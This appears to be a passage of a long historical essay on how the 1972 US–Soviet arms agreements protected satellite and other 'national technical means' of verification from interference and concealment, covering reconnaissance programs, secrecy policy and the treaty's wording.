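# Non-interference with national technical means of verification in the 1972 US–Soviet arms agreements

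## What the 1972 agreements limited and what could be seen from orbit

National technical means of verification (NTM) are a state's own instruments for monitoring another state's weapons from a distance, chiefly satellites but also radars and radio receivers. The phrase became treaty language on 26 May 1972, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against long-range nuclear missiles. The Interim Agreement restricted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire those missiles. Neither agreement let one side send inspectors to the other. Each government would check compliance with its own equipment, and each agreed not to interfere with the other's equipment while it operated lawfully or impede it by deliberate concealment.

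The agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (1973) counted 127 sessions leading to the agreements. Both entered into force on 3 October 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date, while the Interim Agreement was to last five years. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), a US space research center, describes the Interim Agreement as a holding action that bought time for further negotiation.

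Soviet governments had refused foreign inspectors since the 1940s, usually arguing that inspection without disarmament was a form of espionage. They made the same objection to the "open skies" proposal of July 1955, in which the United States suggested that each side photograph the other from aircraft. The argument was self-serving, since secrecy hid Soviet weakness as well as strength, but it had some merit because inspectors counting silos at a missile base would also learn a good deal about how to attack it. By 1972, as SIPRI observed, Moscow had in effect accepted open skies, but only for satellites. Washington had also become somewhat less interested in on-site inspection. American officials conceded that their remote systems were more reliable for verifying limits on numbers. This makes sense because satellites pass over the whole country, including sites that inspectors would not be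 shown.

### The limits

The argument for restricting missile defenses was that they give the other side a reason to build more missiles. The Department of State (1972) described the restrictions in its letter submitting the agreements to Nixon. Each country could have two ABM areas, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each area had a radius of 150 kilometers and could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles, and the centers of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. The agreements also tightly restricted radars, because a large radar takes years to build and a nationwide defense would need many of them. Radars around the capital had to fit within six circles, each at most three kilometers across. Around the missile field, a country could have two large radars and 18 smaller ones.

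The restrictions were close to what already existed. The Soviet Union had 64 ABM launchers around Moscow, according to SIPRI, and the United States had one site nearing completion in North Dakota and had to abandon another in Montana. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one area for each country. The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew, according to the treaty summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

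The Interim Agreement worked as a freeze. Neither side could start a new fixed ICBM launcher on land after 1 July 1972. Submarine tubes could still grow in number, up to a ceiling, provided the owner dismantled an older launcher for each new one above the starting figure. The numbers in the Department of State letter were these:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
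| Submarine launchers, starting figure | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

The first row says "about" because Moscow never stated how many silos it had, so the figure is an American intelligence estimate. SIPRI reports that Washington warned that a basic premise of the agreement would be in question if later intelligence found significantly more. The United States was therefore relying on its satellites to supply the baseline as well as to check compliance with it. Setting a baseline for submarines was harder. The Soviet side claimed 48 boats with 768 missiles, the Americans counted fewer, and the two settled on 740 launchers without agreeing on the number of boats. Part of the trouble was the phrase "under construction", which could cover anything from hull sections in scattered plants to a boat on the slipway.

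That dispute shows why specialists separate monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting evidence, such as a photograph of a hull in a shipyard, and verification is judging whether the hull counts and whether its owner is keeping the agreement. A better camera improves monitoring but may not make that judgment any easier. Harris's *Breakout*, a draft that the RAND Corporation prepared for the US arms control agency around 1976, adopted the agency's definition of verification as the process of assessing compliance with a treaty's provisions.

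### Cameras, film and signals

Three American satellite programs took most of the photographs. CORONA, which first returned pictures in August 1960, searched wide areas. Its early cameras were designed for a ground resolution of 20 to 25 feet, roughly the smallest separation at which two objects can be told apart. By the end of the program, according to the CIA history *Corona*, resolution was five to seven feet directly below the satellite, and planned missions had lengthened from one day to 18 or 20. The last CORONA satellite went up on 25 May 1972, the day before the signing in Moscow.

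GAMBIT, in use from 1963, photographed small areas in fine detail. The first version's resolution improved from four feet to two, according to *Maintaining Global Vigilance*, published by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American reconnaissance satellites. HEXAGON replaced CORONA as the search satellite from June 1971, with resolution better than two feet and nearly 60 miles of film aboard. A single frame could cover a strip 300 nautical miles wide and almost 17 long. When HEXAGON found something new, the NRO pointed GAMBIT at it (McDonald and Widlake, 2012, *Looking Closer and Looking Broader*). The Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON in 1969 to save money, but intelligence officials got it reinstated, partly by showing that the US proposals for SALT all assumed the US would have its pictures, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*.

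None of these satellites transmitted its pictures. The camera wound exposed film into a heat-shielded capsule, which the satellite released over the Pacific. The capsule opened a parachute at about 15 kilometers, and an aircraft trailing a trapeze of cable caught the capsule in mid-air. Technicians then had to take the film to a laboratory and develop it before anyone in Washington could see the pictures. The process sometimes failed. In 1964 a satellite did not respond to weeks of commands to release its capsule, and two farm workers found the charred capsule in the Venezuelan mountains. Even when everything worked, pictures were days old when they arrived, and a mission ended when the film ran out.

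Radio receivers collected information that cameras could not. From 1960 the small GRAB satellites, and then their successor POPPY, intercepted emissions from Soviet radars. Ground stations around the Soviet border, and ships and aircraft beneath the flight paths, picked up telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, which analysts used to work out its performance. Verifying some treaty limits required both photographs and signals. For instance, the two sides agreed to restrict certain radars by their "potential", the antenna's area multiplied by its average power. Analysts could measure the area from a photograph but needed the radar's signal to determine its power.

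The Soviet Union also had satellites, without which the bargain would have made little sense. SIPRI estimated from orbits and launch times that photographic reconnaissance satellites made up 39 percent of Soviet satellites launched in 1971 and 1972, compared with 31 percent of American ones. Most of the Soviet reconnaissance satellites stayed in orbit for eight to 13 days and returned to Earth with their film.

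### "No new ICBM complexes"

American confidence in all this rested on earlier counts of Soviet missile bases from satellite photographs. A 1968 intelligence report stated, "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." (A complex is a base with many launchers.) This was a strong claim to make about the largest country on earth, but according to *Corona*, the analysts reasoned that the photographs would have shown any new complex. By March 1964 the satellites had photographed 23 of the 25 existing complexes, and three months later they had photographed all of them. An undated CIA review from the same decade, *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment 23rd Revision*, still put the total at 25, although it reported that more silos were being built inside them.

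Analysts knew that 25 was the full number largely because the satellites had found no others. That reasoning is circular, but less so because the same cameras often did find new silos. *CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book* (1970) credits the satellites with identifying 215 new ICBM silos between March 1969 and March 1970, 169 of them by CORONA. They also found 65 silos for the SS-11, an ICBM, at two bases that the Soviet Union had built for shorter-range missiles. An analyst who checked only the 25 known complexes would have missed those. The memorandum was written to support a budget request, which was a good reason to pick flattering numbers, but finding silos in unexpected places is still decent evidence that the satellites would have found a whole base.

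The people who ran the satellites were less confident in them than those who read the reports. The Space Review found surprisingly little early doubt in the declassified American records about whether satellites could verify an arms treaty, and some signs that by the early 1970s officials overrated them. During the talks, one NRO officer wrote that the office's representative needed to "temper the optimism" of everyone involved. Even when dedicating a museum display to CORONA, Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said that much of the intelligence needed to verify SALT would come from photographic satellites, "but by no means all".

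### Why silos and not warheads

The 1972 agreements limited things that satellites could observe, such as missile silos and submarines. Silos suit film-return satellites almost perfectly. Building one means digging a large hole in a fixed place over many months, so a week-old picture is as good as a fresh one. Submarines move, but each one spends a long time in a fixed shipyard before it sails.

Satellite photographs show much less about other features of a missile force. The same closed silo can hold a missile with one warhead or a missile with several. In a passage that Harris quotes, the US arms control agency said that limits on quality are generally harder to verify than limits on quantity, and that the number of launchers is easier to monitor than the type of warhead on them. When the American team considered controlling throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, the NRO's observer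 noted that nobody had indicated how to verify it.

Flight tests might have revealed that a missile carried multiple warheads, because it would release several objects in space. The NRO looked for a definition that would ban those tests, but its own satellites also released several objects in space. GAMBIT and CORONA carried two film capsules each, and HEXAGON would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen reviewed the features an observer could measure (when and where the objects separated, and their weight, drag and propulsion) and reported that none distinguished a film capsule from a warhead reliably enough to write into a verifiable ban.

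Mobile missiles pose a different problem because a launcher can move after it is photographed. The Interim Agreement left out mobile ICBMs, and the United States only declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The NRO did estimate the cost of searching for mobile ABM launchers that might be hidden in built-up areas. In its worst case, covering those areas twice every six months would require six HEXAGON missions a year instead of four, at an additional cost of $96 million.

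Visibility from orbit only partly explains what the negotiators chose to limit. The ABM Treaty banned mobile ABM systems and even their development, which satellites cannot observe. SIPRI thought the risk tolerable because a useful weapon needs testing, and tests are often visible from outside. The United States also had its own reasons to leave multiple warheads unlimited. It was already installing them, the Soviet Union was not yet able to, and the United States led by about 5,700 to 2,500 in deliverable strategic warheads and bombs. Still, the agreements did favor things that could be counted. Harris complained that the law protected the indicators that were easiest to discern, which were often less important than accuracy or a breakthrough in missile defense.

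### The odds of missing a silo

A silo is easier to detect than a truck partly because its slow construction gives satellites many chances to see it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each clear look at a site detects a forbidden silo with probability *p*, and that the looks are independent. The chance of missing the silo in *n* looks is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Even if *p* is only 0.5, the chance of missing it in six monthly looks is 0.5^6, or about 1.6 percent.

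If the object is visible for only one look, the same camera misses it half the time. A mobile launcher can be even harder to detect. If it is in the open for three random days in each 30-day month, and the satellite looks once a month, the chance of detecting it in any month is one in ten times one half, or 5 percent. The chance that it goes undetected for six months is about 74 percent.

A violation worth the risk would probably involve more than one launcher, which would make it easier to detect. If an observer gets one independent look at each of ten silos, with a 50 percent chance of detection each time, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.1 percent.

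Concealment invalidates these calculations because a roof over a silo makes every look fail for the same reason, so the looks are no longer independent. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the builder has a cover that always works, and otherwise *p* is 0.5 as before. The chance of a miss after six looks is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^6, or 11.4 percent. An analyst who used the average detection rate of 0.45 per look and treated the looks as independent would get 2.8 percent, about a quarter of the correct figure. More film would help little, since the chance of a miss is still 10 percent after 60 looks. The remaining doubt is whether there is a cover, and only a rule against covers, or someone on the ground to lift one, can reduce it.

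## How satellite reconnaissance won acceptance

In 1955 Soviet officials dismissed aerial photography of their country as espionage, but in 1972 their government promised not to interfere with the American satellites photographing it. Negotiation accounts for only the last part of this change. For about ten years before the negotiations, each government had photographed the other from orbit and tolerated being photographed, while saying as little as possible about either.

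### From Open Skies to the U-2

President Eisenhower made the open skies proposal at a summit in Geneva in July 1955. The US Air Force had issued a formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite four months earlier, according to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007), a guide to the declassified papers. If Moscow had agreed to be photographed from aircraft, it could hardly have objected to satellites later, but it did not agree. An article in the CIA's files, written after the 1972 agreements, says the Russians disparaged the plan as "legalized espionage" and expresses surprise that they later sanctioned far more revealing observation than Eisenhower had proposed.

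From 1956 the United States flew the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, over Soviet territory without permission. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down with a missile and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Eisenhower ended the flights. At a summit in Paris later that month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded an apology. According to War on the Rocks, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, lost patience and told him that a ton of Russian iron probably crossed French space every day without his permission, and he was not making a fuss. Khrushchev replied that he cared only about craft with a man in them, and Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes.

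It is easy to read too much into this remark. Khrushchev was in the middle of an argument, and he had nothing to protest about because the United States had not yet recovered a photograph from orbit. Still, he was drawing a distinction between aircraft and satellites that both governments later observed. An aircraft needs permission to enter another country's airspace, but no treaty stated how high airspace went. In addition, the Soviet Union could shoot down a U-2 in 1960 but not a satellite.

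Eisenhower did not rely on Khrushchev's remark. When the radar-intercepting satellite GRAB was launched in June 1960, he insisted on personally approving each use of it over the Soviet Union, as he had done with the U-2. American officials disagreed about whether to admit that such satellites existed. Richard Leghorn, whose company built the CORONA camera, had argued in April 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, the "worst possible" way for other countries to see them. But an intelligence estimate of August 1960 concluded that Moscow would be compelled to react if Washington acknowledged the program.

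*Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* (Richelson, 2007) reports that President Kennedy chose secrecy, overruling some of his advisers, who repeated Leghorn's point that other countries could more easily portray a covert program as illicit. In March 1962 the Defense Department made every military space program secret, including those that weren't sensitive, because hiding only the sensitive ones would have revealed which they were. At a meeting in October 1960, officials had suggested announcing that successful missions had failed, which would have deceived the American public as well as the Soviet government.

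### The campaign at the United Nations

In June 1962, the Soviet Union formally raised its objection in the United Nations committee on outer space. It proposed a declaration of principles, one of which held that using satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory was incompatible with humanity's aims in space. If the General Assembly had adopted this principle, the Soviet Union could have cited it to justify action against American satellites.

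On 26 May 1962, ten years to the day before the Moscow agreements, Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156*. In it he noted that talks on disarmament and space raised the question of what counted as a legitimate use of space, "and in particular the question of satellite reconnaissance". He ordered a review to make sure that the United States did not give up the satellites in negotiations. The review committee made 17 unanimous recommendations, including that the secrecy should continue.

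According to a summary of the resulting policy in the National Reconnaissance Office's files, officials were to seek acceptance of the principle that space reconnaissance is legitimate, and to defend it if anyone challenged it. They were also to avoid the words "reconnaissance satellites" in public and never to identify the purpose of a military launch. The office also wanted strict control over public statements. American diplomats therefore had to defend space reconnaissance in general while declining to say whether their own country did any. This was awkward, but it let Moscow drop the matter without appearing to have accepted anything in particular.

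By the autumn of 1963 the Soviet delegation had stopped pressing for the ban. On 13 December the General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space that did not mention reconnaissance. The usual explanation, which Richelson also gives, is that Soviet opposition to "space espionage" faded once the Soviet Union was operating its own reconnaissance satellites.

The dates support this only loosely. The first successful Soviet camera satellite, Cosmos 4, flew in April 1962, two months before Soviet diplomats proposed the ban, so for more than a year the Soviet Union campaigned against something it was doing itself. Perhaps it ended the campaign only once it had a working series of satellites to protect, rather than just one. American officials seem to have been unsure what the Soviet satellites were for until about the time the campaign ended. The Federation of American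 Scientists' *In 1963, CIA Said It Had Copies of Soviet Spysat Images* reports that on 3 July 1963 the director of central intelligence, John McCone, told the secretary of state that the CIA had determined that the Soviet Union was taking photographs from satellites. McCone added that the agency had "good reproductions" of the pictures, a remark that nobody has fully explained.

Relations were also improving that summer. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States used its Vela satellites to look for the flash of a forbidden explosion. According to The Space Review, they were the first satellites to verify a treaty. A general Soviet campaign against observation from space would have fitted badly with that treaty. The better relations and the new Soviet satellites both gave Moscow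 reason to drop the campaign, and the timing does not show which mattered more.

Khrushchev became quite relaxed about reconnaissance satellites. In the spring of 1964 he spoke about them several times, suggesting among other things that they made American U-2 flights over Cuba unnecessary. The State Department's intelligence bureau analyzed his remarks. That June, Adrian Fisher of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) proposed that both countries make satellite reconnaissance respectable by depositing photographs with an international organization, which might also interpret them. The CIA objected. According to Richelson, the officials who discussed the idea settled for publishing a RAND Corporation study, based on unclassified sources, of how satellites could verify arms agreements. They set aside a proposal to approach Khrushchev about the success of the American program.

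Similar proposals kept coming up. In 1961 a State Department official had wanted to show Soviet officials a CORONA photograph, and in 1963 the White House ordered a study of telling Moscow about the program. According to the chronology in the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSAM 156 Committee*, the committee studied disclosure in 1963, 1964, 1968 and 1972. Each time, officials who opposed disclosure could point out that silence was working.

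Gerald Steinberg's *Satellite Reconnaissance* (1983) treats the acceptance of satellite reconnaissance as the product of informal bargaining. John Lewis Gaddis, in *The Long Peace* (1987), called the result a "reconnaissance satellite regime", in the sense of a set of rules that states follow whether or not the rules are written down.

### The limits of an unwritten rule

By the time the arms talks opened in 1969, each government knew that the other was photographing it from satellites and allowed this to continue. This arrangement was unwritten and hard to rely on, because neither government had said what else it would tolerate or for how long.

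The United States probably depended on its satellites more than the Soviet Union did. A Soviet analyst who wanted to know how many missiles the United States was building could learn a good deal from newspapers and congressional hearings. An American analyst had no equivalent sources and needed the pictures. Moscow therefore had less to lose if both sides began attacking satellites, but it also had a use for them in watching China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and China was about as secretive as the Soviet Union.

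China made the Soviet Union less likely to attack American satellites. To see why, suppose that a government values its own satellites at *V*, puts the harm of being photographed at *H*, and will lose its own satellites if it attacks the other side's. Attacking is then worthwhile only if *H* is greater than *V*. For the United States, *V* was large and *H* fairly small. The two were closer together for the Soviet Union, which kept more secrets and learned less from photographs of an open society, so it was more likely than the United States to break the arrangement. But the Soviet Union also needed to watch Chinese missiles and divisions, which raised its *V*. This calculation applies to peacetime. In a war, the harm of being observed could rise enough within hours to make an attack worthwhile.

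Soviet silence about photographic satellites in low orbits did not clearly extend to new American satellites that intercepted signals from much higher orbits. Tacit acceptance had developed around what each side had already seen the other do, which was mostly to take photographs from satellites that passed over quickly. In June 1970, the United States launched the first RHYOLITE, which intercepted signals from Soviet missile tests. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometers up, keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can monitor signals from the same region all day.

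In October 1969 Captain John Meceda, who followed the arms control discussions for the NRO, considered whether the United States could challenge the Soviet Union for changing its satellite practices, for example by putting more film capsules on each satellite. He concluded that if such a change was grounds for a challenge, Moscow could challenge the first HEXAGON as soon as it was launched, according to The Space Review. HEXAGON carried more capsules than its predecessors. A rule based on past practice would have suited the United States poorly because it was still developing its satellites.

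It was also unclear how to respond if the understanding broke down. In the National Reconnaissance Office's *Satellite Contingency Planning* (1971), an officer warned that a defensive reaction to suspected Soviet interference might suggest that the United States doubted its right to cross Soviet territory in space. The official American position was that this right was complete. On this view, defending a satellite could weaken the legal case for reconnaissance flights.

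### Bargaining over the clauses

Before the talks began, officials at ACDA and the State Department saw them as a chance to acknowledge the satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office recorded that it had "beaten down" their 1968 paper with help from the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. American officials called the question of whether to acknowledge the satellites the "fact of" issue, meaning the fact that satellite reconnaissance existed, not how it worked.

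To get around this problem, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed in May 1969 a new satellite that the United States would operate openly and solely to verify arms agreements. He circulated a paper with two arguments for it. The first was that using the secret satellites for verification risked exposing them, whereas an open satellite could do the same work without either country admitting to anything else. The second was that if a secret satellite discovered a violation, the United States could base its complaint on the open one. This was a good argument, since a government has trouble accusing another of a violation if it cannot reveal how it knows. The proposal, which was classified top secret, was not adopted.

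The Space Review does not give the reasons for the rejection, but the plan had obvious weaknesses. An open satellite as good as the secret ones would have shown everyone what American cameras could do, while a worse one would have let the Soviet Union know what it could hide from the official verifier. A treaty that protected one designated satellite might also have implied that interfering with the others was allowed. The phrase "national technical means" avoided this last problem because it covered a class of equipment without identifying any of it.

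The Soviet side wanted similar protection. By the time the third round of talks ended in Helsinki on 18 December 1970, the negotiators had discussed verification informally, and an NRO debriefing noted the Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The debriefing listed two implied understandings: neither side would interfere with the other's national means, and neither would use deliberate concealment that departed from its established construction practices. These understandings contained the substance of the non-interference duty, the anti-concealment duty and the current-practices exception in the agreements signed some 17 months later.

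The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon in October 1970, and the following month a rocket fault left an American missile-warning satellite in the wrong orbit. French newspapers reported that somebody had interfered with an American satellite, and NATO officials then worried that the arms agreement might not include a clause against interference. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) replied that it had no information that the Soviet Union had interfered with any of its satellites. It was more concerned that NATO was discussing American "spy satellites" in an international forum at all. The NRO asked the allies to stop discussing the subject, although they were seeking the protection it most wanted itself.

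By early 1972 the draft treaty required each side to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The negotiators had not discussed which principles these were, or what equipment counted as national technical means. The United States therefore planned to enter its own statement in the negotiating record that the obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in the use of national technical means. Major Harold Coyle copied the text of this statement into the National Reconnaissance Office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972).

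The plan depended on the Soviet delegation saying nothing. If one side puts its interpretation on the record and the other doesn't challenge it, the second will find it hard to object later. Soviet officials at the working level had agreed to keep quiet. The word "current" would also have helped to cover the newer satellites, because HEXAGON and the first high-orbit listening satellites were already operating.

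On 2 February the Soviet delegation changed its position. If the Americans made their statement, it would reply that the article was adequate as it stood, that national means should be used in accordance with international law, and that if American practice was legal, no clarification was needed. The "if" in that last point was a problem because the record would then show that the United States had asked Moscow to accept its monitoring practices as lawful and that Moscow had avoided doing so.

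Coyle's memorandum of 16 March gives the position of each American agency:

- The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree to a statement that current practices were legal. They would accept a unilateral American statement if the Soviet side remained silent.
- The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted the United States to declare formally, on the record, that its existing monitoring was lawful.
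- ACDA, the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement on the question. If there had to be one, they wanted it to apply to both the treaty and the agreement on offensive weapons.

Coyle did not record the reasons for either position, but both have plausible ones. The military may have wanted a written statement because it would have to deal with any later challenge. Coyle mentioned speculation that without a statement, the Soviet Union might one day challenge the satellites or the American ground stations in third countries. The case against asking resembled the 1971 warning about defensive reactions. Asking for confirmation of a right suggests doubt about having it, and the US government already knew that the answer would be evasive.

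The National Security Council was supposed to settle the matter within days. The article that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May explicitly protects the monitored side's current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, but not current monitoring practices. Soviet shipyards therefore had an explicit assurance that they could continue as before, which American listening posts lacked.

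### What the treaty added

For low-orbit photographic satellites, the treaty mostly recorded a norm that already existed. If the treaty had created the norm, the Soviet Union should have been interfering with satellites before 1972 and doing less of it afterwards, but the NRO knew of no interference as of early 1971. This is weak evidence for the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union had little ability to interfere, and engineers cannot always tell why a satellite failed in orbit. It is better evidence for the period after October 1970, when Soviet engineers had tested an anti-satellite weapon and Moscow still left American satellites alone. The negotiators had also reached their implied understanding in December 1970, before they had agreed any text.

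But a government that only tolerates something can stop doing so without breaking a promise, and the Soviet reply of February 1972 was worded to keep that option open. The treaty removed that option, at least for monitoring that complied with international law, a standard the text did not define. It also covered equipment according to its function, so a new listening satellite did not have to resemble anything the Soviet Union had tolerated in the 1960s.

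The duty not to conceal was much closer to a new rule. The tacit arrangement had not obliged either side to leave its missiles in view, and hiding weapons from enemy cameras is ordinary military practice, which was apparently becoming more common. In August 1972 Lew Allen, by then a major general running the NRO's west coast office, wrote of the Soviet Union's "increasing use of techniques to avoid satellite detection". Moscow could stop interfering with satellites by simply continuing what it was doing, but it had to give up some concealment, though less than it would have without the exception for current practices. The ban on concealment could be expected to cause more trouble than the ban on interference, because there was less habit behind it.

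### The secret after the treaty

Throughout the talks, both governments avoided the word "satellite". The National Reconnaissance Office described "national technical means of verification" as a vague label that the two sides used "by tacit agreement". For Washington, the label protected ground stations, ships and aircraft as well as satellites, and it spared allied governments that hosted American listening posts from having to explain them. It also let Washington avoid a public admission that might oblige Moscow to protest.

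Soviet leaders had their own reasons for not wanting a treaty to mention satellites openly. They had denounced spying from space at the United Nations, and an open mention would have revealed to Soviet citizens that American cameras regularly passed overhead with their government's permission. In April 1970 the CIA devoted a memorandum to Soviet sensitivity about publicity for satellite reconnaissance. By this time neither government was hiding its satellites from the other, but each kept quiet so that the other would not have to comment on them.

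This arrangement came under strain as soon as the agreements were signed, because the US Congress had to approve them. The National Reconnaissance Office had been preparing for this since at least February, when its *Letter to Ambassador Johnson on "Fact Of"* (1972) noted that officials still had no strategy for ratification. Senators would want to know how the United States could verify the agreements without inspectors. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird thought the government should tell them. In a memorandum of 8 June, he wrote that satellite reconnaissance was already "widely known" and that admitting it would make the assurances about verification credible.

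The National Reconnaissance Office's *White House Decision Not to Disclose "Fact Of"* (1972) traces the drafting of the letter that sent the agreements to Congress. The first draft said, as an example of the non-interference duty, that the Soviet Union would not use anti-satellite weapons against American satellites in orbit. The Joint Chiefs had the passage removed on 7 June, but late that day the National Security Council staff decided to include an example after all. The letter Nixon sent said the duty would "prohibit interference with a satellite in orbit used for verification of this Treaty".

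By then, the State Department, ACDA and the CIA had joined Laird in favoring disclosure. Two aides to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended against it, and Kissinger agreed. On 17 June his deputy told the agencies that the government would not reveal the types of systems it used for verification. The NRO staff guessed that Kissinger thought disclosure would do little to help ratification and saw some risk in how the Soviet Union and other countries would react. They called the decision a "rather sudden and curious turn of events", though they welcomed it.

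When the Joint Chiefs asked about the satellite mentioned in the President's letter, the National Security Council staff told them to regard it as hypothetical. Congress had that letter before it while considering a treaty that depended on real satellites. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had already sent out the National Reconnaissance Office's *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* (1972). The guidance quoted the relevant sentence from the letter and instructed officials not to expand on it in any way without specific authorization.

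The secrecy lasted another six years, although it fooled few people who followed the subject. In 1974 William Colby, now the CIA director, complained that when Congress or reporters asked about verification, officials had to either break the security rules or seem evasive. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, replied that disclosure risked much for little gain. In 1977 Hans Mark, the new director of the NRO, thought the pressure to declassify something would be "too strong to resist".

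The pressure came from SALT II, the next treaty in the series, which President Carter expected to have to defend in the Senate. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and the director of ACDA, Paul Warnke, argued for disclosure in August 1978. Vance's deputy, Warren Christopher, described the audience as people who "want SALT but worry about Soviet cheating". The secrecy was also becoming harder to justify, because William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, had sold the Soviet Union the manual for a CIA satellite whose existence Washington could not officially admit. According to Proceedings (1980), the journal of the US Naval Institute, *The Washington Post* reported the alleged sale on 23 August.

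Carter approved the disclosure on 21 September and made it on 1 October in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He said that photographic satellites helped stabilize world affairs by monitoring arms control agreements. His staff had drafted answers to 31 possible questions and made plans to notify the Soviet government and the allies in advance.

Officials could now say only that the United States photographed other countries from orbit and that this was how it checked Soviet compliance. They could not show anyone the photographs, because the government had decided that releasing them needed more study. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance* (1978) reminded the office's staff that they could not even admit that it existed. The government did not acknowledge until 1996 that it also intercepted signals from space. In 1995,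 the State Department was still worried about reactions in Australia, Britain and Germany, which hosted the ground stations.

American officials had feared since 1960 that admitting to satellite reconnaissance would force the Soviet Union to respond. Two weeks after the speech, the State Department reviewed reactions and found that the feared consequences had not occurred. The fear may still have been justified in 1960, when the Soviet Union had no reconnaissance satellites and had just shot down a U-2. By 1978 it had 16 years of experience with its own satellites, and a treaty protected them. The disclosure was also meant to relieve public concern about SALT, but a November memorandum to the director of central intelligence, which Richelson summarizes, noted that it had failed to do so, as the agency had predicted. Laird had said in 1972 that the satellites were widely known, so many of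 the people who worried about Soviet cheating had probably already taken them into account.

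## What Article XII and Article V say, term by term

Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement set out the same monitoring rules in three short paragraphs, differing only in the name of the agreement. Paragraph 1 requires each side to check the other lawfully, using its own technical means. Paragraph 2 forbids interference with those means, and paragraph 3 forbids deliberate concealment from them. The delegations also agreed that, before ratification, neither side would do anything the agreements would prohibit, so in practice the duties began on 26 May 1972.

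### Monitoring by lawful means

Paragraph 1 requires each side to monitor the other with the technical means "at its disposal" and to respect "generally recognized principles of international law" in doing so. The words "at its disposal" mean that a state must use the equipment it has but need not build anything better.

Neither agreement defines national technical means. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter from a mid-1980s book on verification, calls this surprising because the same governments meticulously defined far less important terms. The American explanation was that some systems were too sensitive to discuss with Moscow, and that an incomplete list would have cast doubt on every system it left out.

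Because the agreements do not define national technical means, the reference to international law has to separate protected monitoring from everything else. It does this fairly well for satellites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives all states free access to outer space, and American officials compared space to the high seas, where any ship may sail. Soviet officials had at first described the space above their country as Soviet airspace. The airspace comparison works badly because the atmosphere turns with the Earth and the space beyond it does not, so the region above a country is always changing.

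The exception is a satellite that stays over one point on the equator. In 1977 several equatorial countries argued that the 1967 treaty had not settled the matter, because they had lacked the scientific advice to participate properly in drafting it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union lies on the equator, so the objection did not come from a party to the 1972 agreements.

Soviet lawyers had a more serious reservation. A 1979 article on space law, which SIPRI quotes, called observation from space unlawful if it collected intelligence for purposes other than monitoring a treaty. But a camera that photographs a missile silo also photographs the airfield next to it, and the American military used the same pictures to choose targets. If the article was right, nearly every reconnaissance satellite spent part of each orbit outside the treaty's protection.

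Flying over another country without permission is not consistent with international law, because states control their own airspace. An aircraft that listens from outside the border does not enter that airspace. Robert Perry's *The Faces of Verification* (1977), a paper by a RAND Corporation analyst, reports that in 1970 the Soviets said they would distinguish permissible "national means" from espionage, such as the U-2 flights. The American delegation, according to Perry, "did not inquire too closely", and it never became clear whether the Soviets objected to the U-2's presence in their airspace or to the detail in its photographs. If they objected to the detail, a satellite with a good enough camera might one day count as espionage too.

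Ground stations in third countries were doubtful for a different reason, which was that the Soviet Union never accepted them as legitimate national technical means. This implied that it was free to interfere with them. Yet it is hard to name a principle of international law that a listening post in an allied country breaks, since it trespasses on nobody's territory and the host government has agreed to it. Moscow never explained clearly in public why it did not press for a definition of "national technical means". American negotiators usually explained that Moscow did not want to recognize the stations explicitly, while Washington would not accept a definition that left them out. The word "national" supports either view, since it could refer to the country that owns a station or the country where it stands.

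The phrase "national technical means" clearly excludes human spying, because a bribed official is not a "technical" means. Perry traces the phrase to the nuclear test ban talks of the early 1960s and attributes the word "technical" to the Soviet side. Neither agreement forbids spying or protects spies, so each side could go on recruiting its own spies and arresting the other's.

In its letter to Nixon, the Department of State wrote that paragraph 1 does not require changes from current operating practices for the systems that each side uses to monitor the other. American officials had wanted to put almost exactly this sentence in the negotiating record, until the Soviet delegation said in February 1972 how it would reply. The sentence in the letter reassured Congress, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to it. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, later described the general problem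 while answering a senator's complaint about Soviet missiles. He said that the United States could say that the Soviet Union had violated the American interpretation of an American statement, "but I am not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets".

### Interference, intended and unintended

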